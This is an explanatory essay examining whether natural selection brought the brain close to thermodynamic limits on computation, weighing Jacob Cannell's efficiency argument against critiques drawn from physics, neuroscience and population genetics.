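# Did evolution under energy constraints bring the brain close to the physical limits of computing?

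## What is the argument that evolution made the brain nearly as efficient as physics allows?

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. In infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). An adult's brain uses about ten times as much energy per gram as the body does on average. Its total power use is still small, usually estimated at 20 watts, which is roughly what a laptop draws. That is enough for a person to see, walk, talk and remember past events.

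Biologists expect the brain to be economical because an animal that gets the same behaviour out of less food has more left for growth and offspring, and animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years. Some writers conclude that the brain must by now compute about as efficiently as the laws of physics permit. Critics agree that natural selection made brains economical but reject this conclusion. They reply that selection could only work on machines that grow from cells and signal with ions, and that the best of these may be far less efficient than the best machine physics allows.

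People often confuse the claim that the brain is efficient given the constraints under which it evolved with the claim that it is near a physical limit. A physical limit would hold for any machine doing the same task at the same speed and error rate, whatever its material. A brain could be as efficient as anything made of cells can be and still use a million times more energy than physics requires.

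### How neurons use energy

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its membrane separates two salty fluids, with more sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) outside and more potassium ions inside. These differences in concentration, called ion gradients, store energy. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 millivolts lower than outside. Proteins in the membrane form pores, called ion channels, that can open and close. When enough sodium channels open, sodium rushes in and the voltage inside jumps by about 100 millivolts. A moment later, potassium flows out through its own channels and the voltage falls back. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its junctions with other neurons, the synapses. There it triggers the release of small packets of a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the next cell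 so that ions flow there too. A typical neuron in the cerebral cortex receives input through thousands of synapses, adds up the small voltages they produce and fires a spike if the total is large enough.

Each of these events slightly reduces the ion gradients. The sodium–potassium pump, a membrane protein, restores them by moving three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in for each molecule of ATP (adenosine triphosphate) it breaks down. Cells make ATP from glucose and oxygen, and its breakdown powers most of their work, supplying roughly 10^-19 joules per molecule. Because neurons use so much of their energy to pump ions back across the membrane, researchers can draw up an energy budget in ATP for each spike and synapse. Neurons also use energy when they are silent, since resting membranes leak ions. Deep anaesthesia stops most signalling but lowers the brain's energy consumption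 by only about half.

Such a budget shows that a brain could save energy by sending fewer spikes, letting fewer ions through for each spike, or having less membrane to keep charged. These savings reduce performance. A small patch of membrane, for instance, holds few channels, so their random opening and closing makes the signal noisier.

### The Landauer bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so two possible starting states end as one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction must pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body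 temperature this Landauer bound is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Overwriting counts as erasure, because the new value destroys the old one. Swapping the contents of two memory cells destroys nothing, and a computer that used only such reversible steps would avoid the bound, though it would have to store more and more leftover outputs. The bound also assumes unlimited time. An operation that must finish quickly and seldom go wrong releases more heat, so a physical limit always refers to a stated task, speed and error rate.

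### The argument in five steps

The evolutionary argument runs as follows.

1. Neural tissue is costly to run.
2. Saving energy in neural tissue raised fitness.
3. Selection had enough time to accumulate the savings.
4. So neural design is energy-efficient.
5. So the brain is near the physical limits of efficient computing.

Measurements establish step 1. Step 2 needs a qualification, because an animal that saves energy by seeing less well may leave fewer offspring. Selection favours saving energy only when the benefit of needing less food outweighs the harm to behaviour. For step 3, defenders can point to the age of the brain's design. In *Principles of Neural Design*, whose theme is efficiency, the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin (2015) describe features that brains have kept for at least 400 million years, and infer that anything so long-lived must work well. The inference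 is reasonable, but a feature can also persist because so much else depends on it that no animal could change it and survive.

The trouble lies between steps 4 and 5. Suppose a real brain uses energy E on some task. Let E_best be the least energy that any design within evolution's reach would use on the same task, at the same speed and error rate, and let E_phys be the least that physics permits. Then

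E / E_phys = (E / E_best) × (E_best / E_phys)

The designs evolution can reach form its feasible set, and the one that uses the least energy for the task is a constrained optimum. Strong selection over a long time pushes E / E_best down towards 1. Step 4 can mean at most this. On a weaker reading, brains use less energy than they would have without selection, which doesn't tell us how close E / E_best is to 1. Step 5, however, concerns the product of E / E_best and E_best / E_phys. If E_best / E_phys is a hundred million, even a brain at the constrained optimum would use a hundred million times the physical minimum.

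To get from step 4 to step 5, the argument needs the further premise that the best design selection could have built from cells, ions and inherited development uses nearly as little energy as the best design physics allows. Steps 1 to 4 give this premise almost no support. Time does widen the range of designs that selection can build, since ion channels and the fatty sheaths that speed up axons were themselves once new, and this helps the argument a little. But after several hundred million years of innovation, nervous systems still signal with ions across membranes, and the premise compares that whole family of designs with everything outside it.

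During a spike, sodium flows into the neuron and potassium flows out, and each cancels the other's effect on the voltage. If the two flows overlap in time, the neuron wastes energy, because its pump has to return the extra ions. The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy* describes how researchers recorded both flows in the axons of rat neurons and found them almost completely separate. The spikes used only 1.3 times the energy they would have used with no overlap. This is good evidence for step 4, at least for those axons. But that minimum applies only to spikes made of sodium and potassium currents. The recordings don't show the least energy that physics requires to send a yes-or-no signal over the same distance.

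### Cannell's strong version

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on the forum LessWrong, defends step 5. His 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the thermodynamic limits on energy for a device of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limits for a device of any size. He compares the brain only with ordinary computers, which erase information as they run, and not with reversible ones. He restricts the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He thinks the case that the brain's circuits are inefficient at multiplying large numbers is quite strong.

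He cares about this because it affects his forecast for AI. If the brain is six orders of magnitude above the practical limits, computer hardware could keep improving by about that factor after machines match the brain. If the brain is already close to those limits, little room remains and progress past that point should be slower.

The essay reaches its conclusion about energy mainly by calculating the least energy that wires and synapses could use, and appeals to selection only in passing. It cites two kinds of convergence as supporting evidence. Primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains together with long lives, and artificial networks trained on natural images develop features like those in the visual cortex, which Cannell reads as two very different processes converging on the same good solution. Such convergence is some evidence about circuits but much weaker evidence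 about energy use, because an artificial network with the same features as a visual cortex can run on hardware with quite different energy needs. Step 5 therefore depends on the calculation. The evolutionary argument is unnecessary if the calculation is right, and too weak to support the conclusion about energy if it is wrong.

Cannell stated the evolutionary claim in a later comment on the forum, which Noosphere89 (2022) quoted in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, asking whether it was true. The comment's central claim is that "evolution reliably finds pareto optimal designs", meaning designs where no available change improves one measure without worsening another. Cannell supported this with the examples of cells, eyes and brains. In his view, brains run close to several limits set by physics, and they probably also come close to Pareto optimality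 among the designs open to them.

These two claims need separating. The strength of the second depends on which designs count as possible, and Cannell was not consistent about this in the discussion under the question. At one point he compared biology with chip manufacturing. An old manufacturing process is not Pareto-optimal, because a later one does nearly everything better, and biology would not be Pareto-optimal either if artificial cells could do everything living cells do orders of magnitude better. That comparison includes every conceivable technology. But when another contributor, Charlie Steiner, objected that no animal gets energy from its food by nuclear fusion, Cannell answered that fusion may be impossible to harness in a cell-sized machine that assembles itself from common elements. The answer is sensible, but it appeals to a constraint on the builder, as his critics do when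 they say that evolution had only cells to work with.

Cannell also argues from a general expectation that evolution produces good designs. In the same discussion, he called evolution "mysterious, subtle, and superhuman" and advised anyone who thinks they have found a design flaw in an organism to assume that they are probably wrong. He bases this on a record of supposed flaws, such as the backward-facing retina of vertebrates, that in his view turned out to be good designs. DirectedEvolution, a commenter and graduate student in biomedical engineering, doubted that the record is a fair sample, since a finding that some mechanism is far from optimal may never be published. Cannell thought the bias would run the other way, because inefficiency in a process under strong selection is surprising and therefore worth publishing, but neither of them counted cases. The advice is a reasonable rule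 of thumb for biologists, and DirectedEvolution's own answer to the question similarly recommends looking harder for a trait's advantage when the trait looks bad. But the advice falls well short of an argument that the brain is near a physical limit.

### What neuroscientists claim

The neuroscientists who have done the most to connect energy with neural design defend step 4, and some explicitly reject step 5.

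Sterling and Laughlin expect natural selection to leave "nothing superfluous", only mechanisms whose benefits justify the resources they use. Their central rule is that the space and energy needed to send information rise faster than the information rate. An axon must be thicker to send more spikes per second. Its diameter grows in proportion to the spike rate, while its volume and energy use grow with the square of the diameter, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples both. An economical brain should therefore send only the information it needs, as slowly as its needs allow, and much of their book explains the layout of real brains in this way.

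The book discusses physical limits at the scale of single molecules. A protein that changes its folded shape can capture, store and pass on one bit at an energy cost that approaches the thermodynamic limit. A spike of 100 millivolts needs far more current than the one-millivolt response to a single packet of transmitter, and the book gives this as the reason brains do as much of their computing as possible with chemistry and small currents. This doesn't show that the brain as a whole is near the limit. The book also opens by comparing the brain with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which it puts at 100,000 times the brain's size and power. But being more efficient than a 1990s machine doesn't show how close the brain is to the physical minimum.

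Laughlin's (2014) lecture abstract, *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?*, bears directly on the missing premise. He writes that efficiency influences the brain at every level, from molecules to the division of labour between circuits, and that many of the constraints on it are inescapable because they are "deeply rooted in cell biology and communications theory". Communications theory applies to any device that sends signals through noise, including one made of silicon, but cell biology constrains only things made of cells. Inescapable cellular constraints keep brains away from the physical limit, however strong the selection for efficiency.

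Others make the same restricted claim about particular features of the brain. Each neuron makes one of billions of possible combinations of ion channels, and Hasenstaub, Otte and colleagues (2010) propose in *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics* that neurons minimise energy use subject to functional constraints. A recent review, *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), attributes low firing rates and other features of neural coding to the pressure to save energy. It cites computer models in which networks trained to use less energy come to signal mostly what they failed to predict. These models show that energy pressure can produce this kind of signalling. They don't show that it did so in animals, because the signalling has other advantages that could also explain why it evolved.

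William Levy and Victoria Calvert are the clearest example of researchers who accept step 4 but deny step 5. Levy and Calvert (2020), *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, starts from the statement that Darwinian evolution tends to produce energy-efficient outcomes. It then defines what a neuron computes and finds that computation "optimal given explicit constraints" when measured in bits per joule, the information processed per unit of energy. It estimates that most of the cortex's energy goes to communication between neurons, which uses over 20 times as much as computation. The published version, Levy and Calvert (2021), *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, raises that ratio to 35. Yet both versions also estimate that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the lowest amount possible.

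Levy and Calvert put E / E_best near 1 for their chosen constraints and the product of the two ratios near a hundred million. They describe the larger figure as a comparison from the simplest physical viewpoint. A limit that allowed for the neuron's speed and reliability would be closer, though how much closer is disputed. The two results show that a scientist can consistently accept a strong form of step 4 without accepting any form of step 5.

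### The reply from biology, and how to test the argument

The general reply to the strong version is that the designs available to natural selection differ from those available to an unrestricted engineer. In the discussion of Noosphere89's question, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated that plants are at least ten times less efficient than the best human equipment at turning sunlight into chemical energy. He anticipated the defence that plants have to make everything out of biological materials by processes a cell can survive, and replied that this was his point, since human engineers work under different constraints. Cannell contested the estimate, arguing that the first stages of photosynthesis do much better than whole crops, but Byrnes's point about constraints would hold even if the gap were smaller.

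The constraints on the brain are fairly concrete. Its cells run on ATP and cannot switch to another energy carrier. Its long-distance signals are movements of ions through membranes, which travel at up to about 100 metres per second. By Cannell's own figures, that is roughly a millionth of the speed of signals in a computer's wires, but no animal has evolved copper axons. A brain also has to develop from a single cell, following inherited instructions, and work while it is still growing. Selection proceeds by small changes, each of which must survive in competition with what already exists. Evolution can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small available change would improve even though a very different design would be better. Steiner described biology as very good at finding solutions and very dependent on its path. His fusion example is an extreme case, because no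 slight change to the gut would start a thermonuclear reaction.

Listing such constraints does not show how much extra energy the brain uses because of them, but several kinds of evidence bear on that question. To use this evidence, we must specify which designs we are comparing the brain with and by what measure, because the brain may be optimal in one sense and poor in another. Population genetics bears on steps 2 and 3. It gives the size of advantage below which genetic drift, the change of gene frequencies by chance, overrides selection, and so shows which energy savings were large enough for selection to act on. Step 4 depends on how closely real neurons and circuits match the designs we would expect if evolution favored saving energy.

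We can check step 5 directly by comparing the brain's energy consumption with the thermodynamic minimum for the same work. If there is a gap, we need to work out how much of it comes from using cells and ions and how much from physics that would constrain any machine. Evolutionary history can show whether lineages stay stuck with designs that use more energy when more efficient ones exist. We also need to examine whether the cells and eyes Cannell cites reached a physical limit, and whether success at copying a gene or detecting a photon gives any reason to expect the same of a brain. How much the evolutionary argument can establish by itself depends on the answers, especially on whether any of them support the missing premise.

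## What does it mean to call the brain optimal?

An optimum is the best of a set of alternatives by some measure. People who disagree about the brain's efficiency have often compared it with different alternatives, by different measures, without saying so.

### Three sets of designs

Evolution's feasible set consists of the reachable designs, those that a lineage can arrive at from existing animals by small mutations. The cellular designs are a larger set, containing everything that a bioengineer with complete control over living tissue could build, whether or not a chain of small mutations leads there. The physical designs are the largest set, containing every machine that the laws of physics permit, including those that nobody knows how to make. Each set contains the one before it, because every reachable design consists of cells and every cellular design obeys physics.

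E_best and E_phys are, as before, the least energy that reachable designs and physical designs need for a fixed task, speed and error rate. Let E_cell be the corresponding figure for cellular designs. Then

E_best ≥ E_cell ≥ E_phys

This holds whatever the facts of biology are. When a set grows, its old best design is still in it, so the new best is either the same design or a cheaper one. The inequality leaves the size of each gap open, but it does split the ratio that the evolutionary argument needs to be small:

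E_best / E_phys = (E_best / E_cell) × (E_cell / E_phys)

E_best / E_cell is the factor by which energy use increases because evolution has to improve the brain by small steps. E_cell / E_phys is the factor by which it increases because the brain is built from cells. Selection for lower energy use, however strong, cannot reduce either factor.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an animal has to send a yes-or-no warning from its eye to its leg muscles within 20 milliseconds, with at most one error in a thousand. Its nerve uses 105 units of energy per message. The best nerve that small mutations could produce would use 100. A bioengineer could reduce this to 20 by rerouting the nerve along a shorter path, but an animal with the change half made would have a nerve that didn't reach the muscles. The most energy-efficient machine of any kind would use 0.001.

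| Set of designs | Least energy in the set (invented) | Energy the animal's nerve uses, relative to that |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by small mutations | 100 | 1.05 times |
| Buildable from living cells | 20 | 5.25 times |
| Permitted by physics | 0.001 | 105,000 times |

A biologist could correctly report that this nerve is within 5% of the optimum, and a physicist could correctly report that it wastes more than 99.99% of its energy. If selection removed the last 5%, the nerve's energy use would fall only from 105,000 to 100,000 times the physical minimum.

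The reachable set also changes over time. Suppose a mutation in some other protein makes a nerve that uses 60 units possible. The animal's own nerve works as before, but its use has gone from 1.05 to 1.75 times the best reachable figure. So a claim that an animal has the best reachable design has to specify the starting point and the time.

A brain that is efficient in the physical sense must also be efficient in the evolutionary sense, because it can't be close to the physical limit while far above E_best, which is higher than that limit. The reverse doesn't follow. Evidence that neurons waste energy compared with other possible neurons would therefore count against both claims, while evidence that they don't would support the physical claim only weakly, by ruling out one way it could be false.

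### The Pareto frontier

The example held everything but energy fixed. Real designs also differ in volume, speed and reliability, and improving one of these usually makes another worse. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier of a set of designs consists of those that no other design in the set dominates.

Knowing that a design is on the Pareto frontier is uninformative unless we also know which alternatives it was compared with. Suppose three more invented nerves have the same volume and error rate. Nerve A uses 100 units of energy and delivers its message in 20 milliseconds. Nerve B uses 40 units and takes 50 milliseconds. Nerve C uses 120 units and takes 25 milliseconds. A dominates C because it uses less energy and is faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. If we add a wire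 of the same volume and reliability that uses 1 unit and takes 1 millisecond, it dominates all three nerves, and A and B are no longer on the frontier.

Even for a named set of designs, being on the frontier is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a brain could be on it and still use much more energy than other designs in the set. The fastest design, for example, is on the frontier however much energy it uses, because no other design matches its speed. Each added measure gives designs another way to avoid being dominated, so far more of them qualify when we compare energy, volume, speed and reliability than when we compare energy alone.

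Cannell often describes the brain's efficiency in terms of a Pareto frontier. In April 2023 a LessWrong member announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and Cannell summarised his position for it. He wrote that the brain is "near the pareto frontier for practical 10W computers" and makes reasonably good trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy, and that electronic computers are approaching the same frontier in a different region. The word "practical" limits the claim to a much narrower set of computers than physics allows. Three months later, the organiser's post announcing the winners, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, described the essay as claiming that the brain is at the Pareto frontier and that this is "a fundamental physical frontier". This is a much stronger claim because it omits the restriction to practical computers.

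In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that the brain is perhaps ten to a hundred times wider than physics requires of a computer with the same power, so on volume alone it falls well short of the limit. He attributes the extra size partly to the need to get rid of heat. A brain a tenth as wide that gave off the same heat would have a hundredth of the surface to lose it through.

He explains the brain's slowness in a similar way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, a brain that draws 10 watts at that rate would draw 10 kilowatts at a million cycles a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He argues that a learning machine limited to 10 watts does better with an enormous memory used slowly than with a small one used fast.

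This is a good explanation of why a brain would trade speed for memory. But it takes the energy per operation as given, and the dispute is about whether that energy is near a physical minimum. A machine that used a thousandth of the energy for the same operations could run a thousand times faster on the same 10 watts, and if it matched the brain in other respects, it would dominate the brain.

### What a physical limit depends on

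The minimum energy needed depends on the task. In another online discussion of the brain's energy use, a commenter compared multiplying two four-digit numbers in the head with doing it on a calculator. He supposed that one switching operation in the calculator uses more energy than one spike in a neuron. The calculator still uses less energy overall, because its circuits suit the job and it needs far fewer operations, whereas the brain has to imitate a calculator with circuits that evolved for other purposes. So a brain could use energy efficiently in each operation but still waste energy on a task by needing too many operations.

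Cannell restricts his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, and he already grants that the brain is poor at such arithmetic, with possible exceptions such as the mathematician John von Neumann. The restriction is reasonable, since selection can only have optimised brains for tasks that affected survival, but it means his conclusion does not cover computing in general. When a reader took him to be calling the brain optimal without qualification, he answered that "optimal" should always be relative to some measure.

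Even for vision, we have to decide how much of the brain's method to build into the task. We could define the task as recognising a leopard within half a second by any method, or as carrying out the same operations as a particular visual cortex. Fewer machines meet the second definition, so its minimum energy is the same or higher. Cannell's calculation mostly uses the second kind of definition. He assumes that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, with a precision of about eight bits (256 distinguishable levels) at the more precise synapses, and he takes the brain's wiring layout as given. A participant in the prize discussion objected that he had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation a synapse performs. On that view, the calculation might give the minimum energy for simulating a brain synapse by synapse, but we can learn little from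 it about the minimum energy for thinking.

Cannell's defence is that artificial networks need similar precision. He says they can run with connection strengths stored at about four bits but need around eight to learn, because learning adds up many small, noisy corrections. This is decent evidence about machines that learn as these networks do, but a quite different method might be able to recognise the leopard with fewer or cruder operations.

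The required error rate also matters. A memory cell keeps its bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes carries the bit over it. In the simplest model, the chance of this is about e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.07 electronvolts, the energy one electron gains across the 70 millivolts of a resting neuron, fails about 7% of the time. A failure rate of one in a million requires a barrier about 20 times the Landauer bound, kT ln 2, and one in a trillion requires about 40 times.

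Cannell's estimates assume that each reliable operation must dissipate energy on this scale. But a carefully controlled device can raise an energy barrier and recover most of the energy when lowering it, so that little is lost as heat. DaemonicSigil, one of the prizewinners, calculated that a device could erase a bit with high reliability using energy on the order of kT, and concluded that Cannell's higher figure was not a universal limit. The energy needed for reliability therefore depends on how the machine works.

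The energy limit on computing depends most of all on whether the machine erases information as it goes. Cannell leaves out reversible computers, which can in principle go far below his limit, because he thinks their drawbacks are enormous. They have to store their leftover results, and they are very sensitive to outside disturbance. They also cannot clear away small errors at each step by overwriting, as an ordinary computer does, so errors build up until the machine has to spend energy removing them.

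DaemonicSigil had focused on the restriction in an earlier post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), objecting that Cannell used thermodynamics to lend authority to arguments that were really about engineering difficulty. Even if the brain were the most efficient computer anyone could build, DaemonicSigil argued, thermodynamics would not be the reason. The prize's organiser was unconvinced at that stage, because Cannell had stated plainly in his essay that its limits apply only to non-exotic machines.

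Cannell did state the restriction, and his reasons for doubting reversible computers are serious. But they suggest only that such machines are impractical, and don't tell us the lowest energy the best possible one would use. Cannell's limit is the minimum for a set of designs that includes brains and today's computers but not everything physics permits. Even if the brain is close to that minimum, it may be far above E_phys.

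Whether the brain counts as optimal also depends on which energy uses are included. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose ways to measure how many bits a system learns per joule, and how many bits of control it has over its surroundings per joule. They warn that the resulting numbers are relative to a benchmark and not universal. They also prove that a device supplied with memory already set to zeros can copy information into it by reversible steps while giving off arbitrarily little heat, so its bits per joule appear to have no upper limit. But resetting the memory for reuse takes energy. If the calculation includes that step, and the machine returns to its starting condition after each cycle, the Landauer bound applies again.

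A brain has to reuse its cells and keep them alive, so comparing its full 20 watts with only the switching energy of an ideal device would be unfair to the brain. Leaving out the upkeep of the brain's cells would be unfair to the other device if that device's figure included its power supply and cooling.

### Wentworth's objection and Cannell's reply

In the discussion of the prize, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued with Cannell about which of the brain's constraints apply to other machines. The question mattered to both because they disagreed about how far and how fast AI could improve once it matched people.

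Wentworth started with the argument about heat, which Cannell had illustrated with the formula for a body that cools only by radiating, as in empty space. Wentworth pointed out that brains and chips lose heat by contact with something cooler, such as blood or a block of metal. He calculated that if we halve every length in a brain, the wires use half the energy, on Cannell's own model. The surface falls to a quarter, so each square centimetre has to pass twice as much heat. But the heat also has half as far to travel, so the same temperature difference can drive twice as much through each square centimetre. The smaller brain would therefore be no hotter. Wentworth said he was not very confident that the last step would work in practice.

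Cannell answered that the result does not hold because of the synapses. Shrinking a brain shortens its wires, which saves energy, but each synapse uses as much energy as before. If a brain shrinks by a factor of X in each dimension, the heat per unit of surface area rises by a factor of X for wiring and X² for synapses.

Another participant suggested a more modest reading to Cannell, that perhaps evolution could have made the brain smaller but did not because cooling takes a lot of an animal's resources. The brain's size would then not be evidence of a missed opportunity. Wentworth tentatively accepted this and based his main objection on it. If the brain is efficient subject to a constraint that engineered hardware does not face, we can learn little about that hardware from the brain's efficiency. Cannell would have to show that the same constraints apply to both. Machines could do far better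 if engineers could escape even one constraint that tightly limits brains.

Cannell replied that the constraints he relied on apply to chips as well as brains. He argued that when components are as small as they can usefully be, sending signals along wires uses most of the energy in any irreversible computer. Heat removal also limits both brains and chips, because the number of components in a solid block grows with the cube of its width, while the surface for cooling grows only with the square. Chips avoid this problem by being flat, but that gives them poorer connections between processors and memory.

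Some constraints do apply to both, and the limit on what cooling can save is a clear example. Wentworth suggested running a computer very cold, since the Landauer bound falls with temperature. At a tenth of the temperature, the minimum heat per erased bit is a tenth as large. But pumping that heat back up to the original temperature takes at least nine times as much energy as the heat itself, so the minimum total is unchanged. No choice of material avoids this, because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

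Wiring energy is a less certain case. Cannell had proposed a lower bound of about 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, but another prizewinner, spxtr, calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data using about 0.05. Such cables are far too thick for the inside of a chip, so the calculation doesn't show that engineers can match the figure there. It suggests that the bound comes from the difficulty of making small, dense wiring and not from thermodynamics alone. By July the organiser, who had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's views to give a talk on them, thought Cannell's physical model of wires was probably invalid, but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

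Wentworth then listed ways a designer might beat evolution. Some features of the human brain, such as the language region Broca's area, may be too recent for selection to have refined them. A designer can also rework a whole system at once and so reach a design very different from the current one. And a designer may face different constraints, with plentiful energy, no birth canal to limit head size and no need to make everything out of cells.

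Cannell disagreed most about recent features, because he regards the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain with little that is new. But he conceded that materials give human technology an advantage over evolution, since engineers don't have to build everything from self-replicating machines that use common, local materials. Jet aircraft and chip factories depend on rare elements and on processes too energetic for a living cell. He thinks the main benefit is higher energy density, which is useful for engines and fast processors.

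If the need to self-replicate from common materials limits the brain's speed, it may also limit its energy efficiency, however strong the selection for efficiency was. Wentworth is right that each constraint has to be examined separately before anyone applies a conclusion about brains to machines in general.

Cannell is right that naming a constraint is not enough, because removing one lowers the minimum energy only if it was keeping energy use up. A larger birth canal would allow a larger brain, but gives no reason to expect each spike to use less energy. Plentiful electricity lets a machine outperform the brain while wasting far more energy. A commenter on Cannell's essay similarly noted that birds fly a long way per calorie, but an aircraft gets from New York to London sooner, and the trip may cost less because its fuel is so easy to obtain. Wentworth was mainly asking whether machines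 could outperform brains, and many of his examples answer that question without showing that machines could do the same work with less energy.

If wiring and heat removal impose the same minimum on brains and chips, we would learn something about chips from a brain close to that minimum. That inference would rest mainly on the physics of wires, and the brain's long history under selection would add little.

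### Three reasons an evolved design may be improvable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had sorted such cases more systematically in "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), a chapter about human enhancement by drugs, genes and other means. They say that anyone who proposes an improvement to the human body should be able to explain why it has not already evolved, and they describe three kinds of good answer.

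First, the trade-offs have changed. Evolution fitted the body to an environment in which food was often scarce, so a brain that used more energy to think better might have been a disadvantage then but an advantage now. Second, selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people may want other things, such as happiness. Third, evolution worked under restrictions. It could not make certain materials or structures, it could get stuck at a local optimum, and it may not have had time to adapt to recent conditions.

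These answers change different parts of a claim about optimality. A new environment changes how much each property is worth, and so which point on the frontier is best. New values replace the measure used to judge designs. For example, multiplying large numbers matters far more to people now than it ever did for survival and reproduction. Lifting an evolutionary restriction enlarges the set of possible designs. Most of Wentworth's list consists of such restrictions, although plentiful energy is a changed trade-off.

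Of Bostrom and Sandberg's categories, only the restrictions bear directly on E_best / E_phys, because that ratio holds the task and the measure fixed. Changed trade-offs can even favour higher energy use, since the best brain for its owner may well use more energy than ours where food is plentiful. The categories give reasons why an evolved design might be improvable, but not by how much. A restriction on materials could account for a few per cent of the brain's energy use or nearly all of it.

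## Was selection strong enough to make brains cheaper to run?

Steps 2 and 3 of the evolutionary argument are that saving energy in neural tissue raised fitness, and that selection had enough time to accumulate the savings. A mutation that slightly reduces a brain's energy use begins in a single animal. That animal may die young for reasons unrelated to its brain, or it may breed but by chance not pass the mutation on. Such accidents cause genetic drift, which can outweigh a small advantage. Both steps therefore depend on how many extra offspring a given energy saving produces.

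### How small a saving can selection act on?

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional fitness advantage of one genetic variant over another. Suppose that fitness rises in proportion to the resting energy an animal saves, so that an animal needing 1% less energy at rest leaves 1% more offspring. This probably overstates the benefit for animals with plenty to eat. The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's resting energy use, so a mutation that cuts the brain's use by 1% saves 0.2% of the total, and s is about 0.002.

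The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance changes gene frequencies as much as in the real one. Ne is usually far smaller than the number of animals alive. Geneticists often use a long-term Ne of about 10,000 for humans. Drift overrides selection when s is below roughly 1/(2Ne), which is 0.00005 for this population size. The mutation that saves 1% of brain energy has an advantage 40 times as large, so selection can act on it.

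Even so, most such mutations disappear. A single new copy has about a 2s, or 0.4%, chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a 0.005% chance, because a population of 10,000 carries 20,000 copies of each gene and each is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later copies. Selection thus makes the useful mutation 80 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, but the mutation still has to arise about 250 times, on average, before it becomes fixed.

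That can take a long time. Suppose the saving requires a change to one particular letter of DNA, which occurs in about one gene copy in a hundred million each generation, roughly the human mutation rate. The change then appears once every 5,000 generations, and 250 appearances take 1.25 million generations. That is just over a million years for an animal that breeds at one year old, but about 30 million years at 25 years per generation, much longer than the human line has existed. The wait is shorter if many different mutations would produce a similar saving. Animals in general have had several hundred million years, which is ample time for savings of this size to evolve, but features that appeared only in recent human evolution may not have had enough time.

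The smallest saving that selection can act on, by this calculation, is 0.025% of the brain's energy, since a fifth of 0.025% is 0.005%, or 0.00005. The cut-off is gradual. A standard formula due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance of fixation for one new copy as

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s))

where s is the advantage of carrying one copy and carrying two doubles it. For a wasteful mutation, s is negative. With Ne at 10,000, the formula gives the following results.

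| Change in the brain's energy use | Size of s | Chance of fixation if the change saves energy, relative to a neutral mutation | Chance if it wastes energy, relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 80 times | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 8 times | 0.003 times |
| 0.025% | 0.00005 | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.0025% | 0.000005 | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |

A mutation that wastes 0.0025% of the brain's energy is almost as likely to spread as one that saves the same amount.

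The assumption that fitness rises in proportion to energy saved has some theoretical support for single cells. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) takes the share of a cell's total energy budget that a trait uses and subtracts it from fitness. It also describes an experiment in which researchers made *E. coli* bacteria produce the proteins for digesting lactose when no lactose was present. Growth slowed by more than the proportional rule predicted, though the useless proteins may have done harm in other ways besides using energy.

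The rule is less secure for animals. A well-fed animal may gain little from needing less food, and an active animal uses much more energy than a resting one, so its brain's share is below 20%. But during a famine, a small saving might decide whether the animal survives. If saving 1% of resting energy brought only 0.1% more offspring, the cut-off would rise tenfold, to 0.25% of brain energy. Selection could still act on a 1% saving in brain energy, but only just.

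### The drift barrier

Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist and co-author of that review, has argued that selection can improve any trait only until the next available improvement is too small to outweigh drift. *GTDrift* (2024), which describes a database for studying such effects, calls this limit the drift barrier. Like Schavemaker and Lynch, it treats a mutation as effectively neutral when s is smaller than 1/Ne. This threshold is twice the one used above and would put the cut-off for a human brain at 0.05% of its energy, but the difference hardly matters because the change from drift to selection is gradual.

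The best-known application of Lynch's theory is to mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour copying DNA more accurately. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* (2026) explains that selection in a small population may be too weak to favour a slight gain in accuracy. As the theory predicts, single-celled organisms with complex cells, which have enormous populations, have mutation rates a hundred to a thousand times lower than those of vertebrates. It is less clear whether the theory also explains the differences among mammals.

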